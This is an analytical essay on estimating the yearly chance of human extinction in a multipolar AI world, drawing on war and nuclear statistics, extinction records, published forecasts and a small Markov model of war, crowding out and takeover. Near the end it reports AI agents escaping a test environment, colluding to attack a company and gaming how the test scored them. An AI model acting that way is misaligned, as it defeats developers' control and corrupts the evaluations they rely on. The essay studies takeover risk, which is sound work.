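Wars are common enough to count. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), which builds on *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), analyses 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−0.53), so about 30 percent as many wars exceed a death toll ten times higher.

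With a decline this slow, the average is a poor guide to the worst case. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to figures in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). Spread over all 95 wars, the deaths in the Second World War alone add 175,000 to the average, which is 22 times the toll of the median war. The average therefore depends mostly on the largest war so far. An average calculated in 1913 would have been far smaller and would not have shown how deadly the world wars would be.

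Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War at 43 percent per century, or about 0.6 percent a year. The recent scarcity of large wars would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing evidence that they have become less likely, though many people already think they have. Only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, but 62 percent of the histories Clauset simulated with a constant risk contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, prefer to count battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, because this measures the danger to a random person. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier.

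It is tempting to extend his curve until it reaches everyone alive. Of the 95 wars, 51 were large enough to be on the fitted part, so the yearly rate of wars with more than x deaths would be

(51/95) / 1.91 × (x / 7,061)^(−0.53).

The exponent has a standard error of 0.07, which makes a large difference at the far end:

| Exponent | As large as the Second World War | A billion deaths | Eight billion deaths |
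|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.8% a year | 0.12% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 0.53 | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 0.60 | 0.3% a year | 0.02% a year | 0.007% a year |

In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset discussed his estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median was 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance of less than 400 years and a 5 percent chance of more than 11,000. He warned against treating such numbers as predictions. He said the same rules can't have held throughout human history, because a war that large would then probably have happened already.

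The last column has a worse problem. On the same curve, wars with 16 billion deaths would be 69 percent as common as wars with eight billion, although there aren't 16 billion people to kill. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way around this. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including civilians. If H is the number of people alive and L is the smallest death toll in the analysis, they replaced each death toll y with

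z = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L)).

For ordinary wars z is almost the same as y, but it grows without limit as y approaches H. They fitted a curve to z and then converted the results back to y. Among recorded conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, adjusted to today's population, the average death toll was 18 million. The fitted curve gave a true average of 37 million, which is higher than the recorded one because two thousand years is too short to contain many of the worst wars.

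In Cirillo and Taleb's model, however, the chance that a war kills everyone is zero, since z would have to be infinite. Clauset's curve gives about 0.02 percent a year for the same event. Both curves fit the wars that have happened, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of formula. The deadliest conflict on Cirillo and Taleb's list relative to population, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China, killed no more than 19 percent of the people then alive, so the data don't show how likely a war is to kill a larger share.

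Historical data on how often large wars start may apply to artificial minds better than data on how large wars get. Clauset found that large wars started at a steady rate over two centuries, even though population, technology and the number of states all changed enormously, and he calls this a mystery. Economic growth also became several times faster, yet wars did not start more often, which is a reason to doubt that the danger of war rises when the economy doubles faster.

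The size of a war depends on escalation. Clauset, Walter and colleagues divided each year's deaths by the previous year's and found that a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to shrink, but wars between states remained at risk of growing. A war between sovereign AI powers would presumably be more like a war between states, and it might have less to stop it from growing if there were no human soldiers or voters to tire of it.

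### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the same formula, the highest yearly rate p that still gives n years of peace a 5 percent chance is

p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. Eighty years therefore allow a risk of up to 3.75 percent a year. This is an upper bound and not an estimate. At 0.5 percent a year, 80 years of peace would have had a 67 percent chance, and at 0.01 percent a 99 percent chance, so the record can hardly distinguish between two rates that differ fiftyfold.

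Published estimates also draw on near misses, expert opinion and forecasts. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines these and estimates the risk at 0.38 percent a year for those two countries. Rethink Priorities puts the risk of nuclear war between any countries at 1.1 percent a year. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* gives 20 to 50 percent per century, or about 0.2 to 0.7 percent a year. The highest figure is an upper limit of 7 percent a year, which *Time to nuclear Armageddon* (2019) cites from work by Barrett. If the risk had been that high since 1945, the chance of reaching today without a nuclear war would have been about 0.3 percent.

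*A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes the ways a nuclear war could begin but does not estimate its probability, because that would take more analysis than fits in one paper. The engineer Martin Hellman argues that even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred is useful. He writes that a failure rate of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, since it is comparable to the risk from an extinction-level asteroid. At 1 percent a year, someone who lived for 80 years would more likely than not see a nuclear war.

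Very few of these wars would be expected to end in extinction. The problem profile puts existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01 percent per century, or about one in a million per year, which is close to the bound for natural causes. It also reports other estimates from 0.005 to 1 percent. Its own figures imply that only one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be an existential catastrophe.

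The nuclear peace is the closest precedent for a world of rivals that could destroy one another, but the people who kept it expected to die if it failed, and ems with backups would have less to fear. The record is also short, because its eighty years contain only four or five doublings of the world economy. The rule of three therefore allows a hazard of 0.6 or more per doubling, which puts almost no limit on the total risk over the 24 doublings that Hanson expects of the em era.

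### Relatives, peoples and horses

Humans have often been the more capable newcomers. Several other human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and all have since died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. The Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. If their extinction took 5,000 years, the rate was roughly 0.02 percent a year, or 0.5 percent per 25-year generation. That happens to match the chance per generation that Caplan chose for ems expropriating humans, but it rests on a single case, which attracts attention because it ended in extinction.

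The record for other animals is much larger. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900, out of 29,400 evaluated. Over about 120 years, that is 0.016 percent per species per year, nearly 80 times the natural rate. This average is probably too high for humans, at least while emulated or artificial minds leave some habitable land. Many of the lost species lived in only a few places, whereas humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which usually protects a species.

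When human societies met much stronger ones, even enormous losses often left survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same proportional loss worldwide today would leave 800 million people. However, many smaller peoples disappeared completely, and their invaders, unlike machines, also needed farmland and clean air to live. Ems carry no diseases, though, so a plague would have to be deliberate or the result of a laboratory accident.

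Horses are the standard example of workers who lost their usefulness. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives about 26 million horses in the United States in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, a fall of about 7 percent a year. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* estimated that horses lost 95 percent of their jobs and expected people to lose at least as large a share. The horse population later recovered to nearly 10 million, mainly because people enjoyed having them. The fall was fast because owners decided how many foals were born and sent unwanted animals to the slaughterhouse. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children, so losing their jobs wouldn't reduce their numbers in the same way unless they also lost control of their food or reproduction.

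### How long do owners keep what they own?

If humans are to live on capital, the most relevant record is how long past owners kept theirs. The 2015 list from AI Impacts proposes using past expropriations to estimate this but gives no data.

A crude count illustrates such a study. The eight great powers of 1900 (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Japan and the United States) give roughly 1,000 country-years up to now. Russia took nearly all private land and companies after 1917. If we count only that case, the rate is 0.1 percent a year. If we also count East Germany and the parts of Austria-Hungary that became communist after 1945 as two more cases, it is 0.3 percent. At these rates, owners would almost certainly keep their property for two years. Their chance of keeping it for 2,000 subjective years would be 14 percent at the lower rate and 0.2 percent at the higher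 one. An even chance would require a rate of about 0.035 percent a year, or one expropriation in 2,900 years, which is longer than any of these states has existed.

A count of whole countries also misses expropriation that targets one group within a country, which is the kind humans would have most reason to fear. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. Many lost their farms and businesses while other Americans' property stayed safe, so the count includes no expropriation for that year. Biological humans would be at least as easy to single out. A useful study would therefore have to follow minorities, especially rich ones with little power, and their rate of expropriation would almost certainly be higher than the rate for everyone.

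### Histories that nobody survived to study

Human historians will always find that humans have never gone extinct, whatever the true rate of extinction has been, so our long survival might be worthless as evidence about that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this concern by assuming that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past.

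If that step could happen by chance in any year, the bias is small. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would mostly be those that reached it early, so they would have short pasts. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high rate. Even if the step was extremely unlikely in any one year, the extreme bound only rises from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. A long past would tell us nothing about the rate if science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, because every surviving species would then have the same long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

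The same correction can be made for nuclear war. Suppose that a fraction e of nuclear wars would kill everyone. We could never have observed those wars, so the peace is evidence only about the rest, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − e)n).

If one in a thousand nuclear wars would kill everyone (e = 0.001), the bound stays close to 3.75 percent. If half would, the bound doubles to 7.5 percent. The bias therefore matters most for the kinds of disaster that are most likely to kill everyone when they occur.

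Ems could observe human extinction, so their records of how long humans had survived among them would not have this bias, though the surviving humans would still be subject to it.

### Which comparison is the right one?

People disagree more about which record applies than about what each record shows. When humans became the most powerful species on Earth, all the other human species died out. The great apes survive, though most are close to extinction. About 2 percent of vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. Cattle now number over a billion because we find them useful. These animals all lived beside the same dominant species, but their chances of dying out ranged from nearly zero to 100 percent.

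Biological humans would resemble several of these earlier cases. Like the Neanderthals, they would need land that others could use. Like horses, they would have lost their work. Like many conquered peoples, they might have treaties and property that the newcomers had agreed to respect. But unlike horses or Neanderthals, humans would have designed their replacements and owned most of the new economy when it began. These advantages could make humans much safer than the comparisons suggest, or they could disappear within a few months. We have no earlier case to check.

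Averaging the records doesn't remove the problem, because the highest rates dominate the average. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the bound of one in 870,000 a year is the right guide, and assigns the remaining 10 percent to the Neanderthals' rate of 0.02 percent a year. The average is about 0.002 percent a year, nearly twenty times the bound. Almost all of it comes from the Neanderthal rate, which they think is probably the wrong guide, so raising their confidence in that rate from 10 to 20 percent would nearly double the average.

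## How would one build an estimate, and what do published numbers imply?

Many forecasters have simply stated a probability rather than choose between historical records. No published figure seems to give a yearly rate of human extinction for a world of many powerful minds. The closest figures define the disaster differently and cover different time periods, and most don't specify whether one power or many would be in charge.

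### What the published figures measure

The published estimate closest to this risk is Critch's, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gives a 50 percent chance that humans gradually give up control and everyone dies, a process he calls multipolar. He thinks it would most likely become irreversible between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He adds a 35 percent chance that humans lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and everyone dies as a result. Critch confirmed on LessWrong that he had kept the two dangers separate, so together they give an 85 percent chance that everyone is dead by 2050.

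His 50 percent covers all possible futures, including those in which humans never get past early AI, so it understates the chance of extinction given a multipolar world. By his figures, humans get past early AI in 65 of every 100 possible futures and gradually go extinct in 50 of those 65, or 77 percent. If one power took over in some of the 65, the percentage for the multipolar ones would be higher.

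Carlsmith (2021) estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 was about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He defines the catastrophe as AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and permanently disempowering almost all humans, even if those humans survive. He focuses less than some writers on scenarios where one actor comes to dominate the world, but his estimate doesn't exclude them.

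In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records on short-term questions) debated their forecasts for months. The median specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left, and the question covered every kind of AI world. Excluding people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

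The largest surveys define the outcome less precisely. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Respondents to one question estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent.

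The latest round collected answers in December 2024, but the results weren't published until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 percent. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to select the invitees. The question doesn't specify a time period or how power would be divided.

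Several AI researchers have recently given estimates. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about interviews with AI company staff, gives two estimates without a time period. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent.

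The interviewers approached people they knew rather than sampling at random, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree. The choice of audience can change the results greatly. At a public event at Harvard, people answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question before the discussion. Their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median expert's estimate was 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. Such a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive, so turning these figures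 into extinction estimates also requires the probability that the catastrophe leads to extinction.

### From a chance to a yearly rate

If the danger stays constant, a chance P over T years implies a yearly rate of

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

For example, a 50 percent chance over 50 years is 1.4 percent a year. The table shows the same conversion for the forecasts that specify a period.

| Forecast | Outcome | Only if power is divided? | Chance | Yearly rate |
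|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, gradual loss of control | Extinction | Yes | 50% by 2050 | 4.5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | No | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Disempowerment | No | Over 10% by 2070 | Over 0.2% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Disempowerment | No | 5% by 2070 | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid AI progress | Over a tenth of people die | No | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
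| Tournament, specialists | Extinction | No | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | No | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |

The highest extinction rate is about 900 times the lowest. This comparison leaves out the researchers' 10 percent estimate because it has no stated time period. Spread over 50 years, it would be 0.2 percent a year, and over 500 years, 0.02 percent a year.

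Humans can go extinct only once, so the rate for Critch's gradual danger is calculated from the combined rate for his two dangers. Together they leave a 15 percent chance of survival after about 25 years, which implies a combined rate of ln(1/0.15)/25, or 7.6 percent a year. The gradual danger accounts for 50 of the 85 percentage points of extinction risk, so its share of the combined rate is 4.5 percent a year.

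But he thinks the danger changes over time. He places 28 points of the early danger before 2030 and 40 points of the gradual one between 2030 and 2040. At most 72 of every 100 histories would therefore reach 2030 with the outcome undecided, and 40 of those would be lost in the next ten years, at a rate of at least 8 percent a year. Reading his 50 percent as the risk over 50 years would give 1.4 percent a year, so mistaking the period changes the estimate here as much as most disagreements about AI do.

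The institute's three dates let us check whether experts expect the danger to be constant. With rapid AI progress, their medians imply about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year for the rest of the century. This is surprisingly even, since most of the danger should arrive in a short burst if it built up with the subjective time of fast minds, or with the doublings of an economy that grew every month. These experts may think that danger builds up with calendar time, or they may not expect AI to speed up the economy that much. We can't tell which from the medians, and the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people.

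### A small model with invented inputs

Since no forecast separates the routes to extinction in a multipolar world, it is worth building a small model that does. All its inputs are made up, and only the method deserves any trust. Suppose that in each year of a multipolar world:

- a great war breaks out with a chance of 1 percent, and kills all humans in a fifth of cases;
- machines crowd humans off the Earth's land or ruin its climate for good with a chance of 0.5 percent, and everyone dies;
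- one power takes over with a chance of 5 percent, and humans die out as a result in a fifth of cases.

Otherwise the next year begins with the same chances. If humans survive a takeover, the model treats them as permanently safe. It also leaves out the small chance that two of these events happen in the same year.

While power is divided, humans die out at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 percent a year. Some event ends the multipolar world at a rate of 0.7 + 5 = 5.7 percent a year, so it lasts about 17 or 18 years on average. The chance that humans die out while power is still divided is

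0.7 / 5.7 ≈ 12 percent,

and the chance that they die out under a single power is

(5 / 5.7) × 0.2 ≈ 18 percent.

Humans survive under a single power in the remaining 70 percent of histories.

The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input at a time is cut to a third of its starting value or tripled. Changing how often wars happen has the same effect as changing the share of wars that kill everyone, so these two inputs share a row.

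| Input | Extinction while power is divided | Extinction in total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 12% | 30% |
| Frequency of great wars, or share that kill everyone | 10% to 18% | 28% to 34% |
| Crowding out | 7% to 25% | 25% to 40% |
| Takeover by one power | 30% to 4% | 44% to 24% |
| Share of takeovers that kill everyone | 12% either way | 18% to 65% |

War affects the total risk least, mostly because the inputs make fatal wars rarer than the other routes to extinction. The total depends most on what a sole ruler would do with humans, but this has no effect on the risk of extinction while power is divided. That risk depends mainly on how soon a takeover comes and how likely humans are to be crowded out. If all five inputs were wrong by a factor of three, the total could be anywhere from 8 to 87 percent, depending on the direction of the errors.

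In the takeover row, more frequent takeovers lower the total risk because the model gives a multipolar world no other way to become safe. Without a takeover, war or crowding out would eventually kill all humans, whereas a ruler would spare them four times out of five. Over a short period, however, more frequent takeovers raise the risk. Humans die out within ten years in 9 percent of histories if the annual chance of a takeover is 1.7 percent, in 13 percent if it is 5 percent, and in 19 percent if it is 15 percent. Someone who cares about the next decade and someone who cares about the next thousand years could therefore agree on every input and still disagree about whether a takeover would make humans safer.

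Adding a fourth event would change this. If the powers had a 5 percent chance each year of agreeing on a permanent treaty that protected humans, the total probability of extinction would fall from 30 to 16 percent. Omitting the treaty therefore changes the estimate more than most threefold errors in the inputs would. In the other direction, if humans who survived a takeover still faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, they would die out within a century of the takeover in about 7 percent of all histories.

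Published rates can replace the invented ones, but only roughly. With Critch's 4.5 percent a year instead of 0.7, the chance of extinction while power is divided rises from 12 to 47 percent. With the superforecasters' 0.005 percent, it falls to 0.1 percent, which is still too high because their figure includes extinction under a single AI.

### Markov models and growth models

In a model like this, called a Markov model, the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. Larger Markov models of civilisation include states such as pre-industrial, industrial and interstellar, and allow civilisation to collapse and rebuild several times. Researchers usually use them to estimate the chance that intelligent life spreads to the stars. That is the wrong endpoint for estimating whether biological humans survive, because machines could reach the stars after every human had died.

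The method is still useful, because extra states can record damage. After a great war that left some people alive, humans might no longer be able to defend their land. Suppose such a war moves the world permanently into a damaged state where crowding out has a chance of 5 percent a year instead of 0.5, and everything else stays the same. About half of the damaged worlds then end in extinction while power is still divided:

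5.2 / 10.2 ≈ 51 percent.

With this state included, the chance of extinction while power is divided rises from 12 to 17 percent, and the total chance rises from 30 to 34 percent. War is no more frequent or deadly than in the first version, but it matters more because it makes the other route easier.

Rethink Priorities offers a more flexible tool. Its model covers 20 combinations of how risk changes and how the value of the future grows, and an interactive notebook lets users enter their own risk path. Unlike the framework it builds on, the model can work in units shorter than a century. But the user has to supply the risk, and the model then calculates the value of reducing it, for example by 0.01 percent. That value depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts, which would be a serious difficulty in a world of ems, where a treaty that held for a subjective century might be over in five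 weeks of calendar time.

Economic models of growth and danger mostly answer another question, which is how much risk a society should accept in order to get rich. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked on this, as have Trammell and Aschenbrenner. In a simple version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries an extinction risk of δ a year, and society can stop using it after T years and keep what it has gained. If wellbeing is v + ln c, where c is consumption compared with today's, the best stopping time maximises e^(−δT)(v + gT), which gives

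T = 1/δ − v/g.

Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year, growth is 10 percent, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it (v = 6). Society should then go on for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. This result depends heavily on how much people care about getting richer. If wellbeing is instead v + 1 − 1/c, which cannot exceed 7 however much people consume, society should stop after only 4.5 years, accepting a 4.4 percent risk.

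Neither result is an estimate of the danger, because the calculation takes δ as an input. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of safety spending, it also requires a single planner, which a multipolar world lacks.

### Should anyone give a number?

Some critics think nobody should put a figure on a danger like this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Hubinger's 10 percent forecast is hard to falsify even though it has a deadline, because human survival to 2036 is the more likely outcome under the forecast, and extinction would leave no one to check it.

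Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the methods behind such figures. They argue that research on existential risk relies on simplistic models that consider one threat at a time, and on expected-value calculations that are hard to justify under so much uncertainty. In their view, this pushes the field away from the best practice in disaster research and climate science. They also want to study how humans might die out separately from how bad that would be, because definitions based on lost value build one group's morals into the analysis. The small model above counts bodies, so it avoids that last problem, but its first version is a list of threats, and adding the damaged state fixes only one of its many omissions.

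A more practical reason for doubt is that survey answers depend on the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Nobody can fully explain the 56-year gap between two questions that sound almost the same, and a probability of extinction is surely no easier to judge than a date for automation. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high, and Hinton said of his that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

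Carlsmith knows these problems and describes his own estimate as highly unstable. He replies that if we care about the future and try to influence it, our actions will often express "bets" about it, even if we never make a forecast. A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose that a treaty would cost everyone 1 percent of their income each year and would halve a yearly extinction risk h, and that people value their lives at 100 years' income. Halving the risk is then worth 0.5h × 100, or 50 times h, in years of income per year. The treaty is worth its cost if

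50h > 0.01, that is, if h is above 0.02 percent a year.

A government that rejects the treaty to save money is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if its ministers refuse to name a figure.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral. It does not show that point estimates are reliable, because the decision requires only judging whether the risk is above or below 0.02 percent. The tournament's specialists, at 0.04 percent, would sign the treaty, while the superforecasters, at 0.005 percent, would not. A more careful estimate within either group would hardly ever change that group's answer. So a range is often enough, and where the range crosses the threshold, giving a single number in the middle would hide that. The critics' case is strongest against treating 10 percent as a measurement, and much weaker against using rough figures to find out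 which disagreements affect a decision.

### What should change the inputs?

The model's inputs are easier to test than its result, because some of them concern events that people would survive. Experience could soonest correct the estimate of the annual chance of takeover. If the true chance were 5 percent a year, power would have a 36 percent chance of remaining divided for 20 years. If it were 1 percent a year, that chance would be 82 percent. Twenty years without a takeover would therefore favour the lower figure by 2.3 to 1. A steadily growing gap between the leading AI project and its rivals would be a reason to raise the estimate long before the 20 years were up.

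We would learn much less from the same 20 years without a great war, since peace would be likely at either 1 percent a year or 0.1 percent. The share of wars that kill everyone depends on weapons, and laboratory work could provide evidence about those. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a virus doesn't assemble itself from its parts. The sequence, the temperature and the order all have to be right. The estimated share should rise if automated laboratories began to solve such problems without expert help, and fall if vaccines and sealed shelters improved faster.

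Legal changes would be the most informative events for estimating the risk from crowding out. Laws that guaranteed people food or land whatever they earned, passed while most people still had jobs, would be a reason to lower the 0.5 percent estimate, as would an agreement between the major powers to limit waste heat. If energy use doubled every year and neither existed, that would be a reason to raise the estimate several-fold.

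The total depends most on how a ruling AI would treat humans, so evidence about that is the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to get. Recent incidents help a little. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it. This is good evidence that many AI agents can cooperate on something their developers never wanted, so it should make collusion among AIs seem more likely. It is very weak evidence about whether they would let humans live, because harming people wasn't a way to score well on the test.

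Larger accidents would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. In 2022, the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about extinction, but here they are more pessimistic. Both groups give even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, so their forecasts can be scored within a decade.

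How governments responded would matter as much as the event. Some of the institute's forecasters expected warnings like this to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. Both groups saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. The American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but this didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. If no new rules followed a disaster on that scale, that would be a reason to raise the estimate for crowding out in particular, because governments would have the most time to act against that danger.
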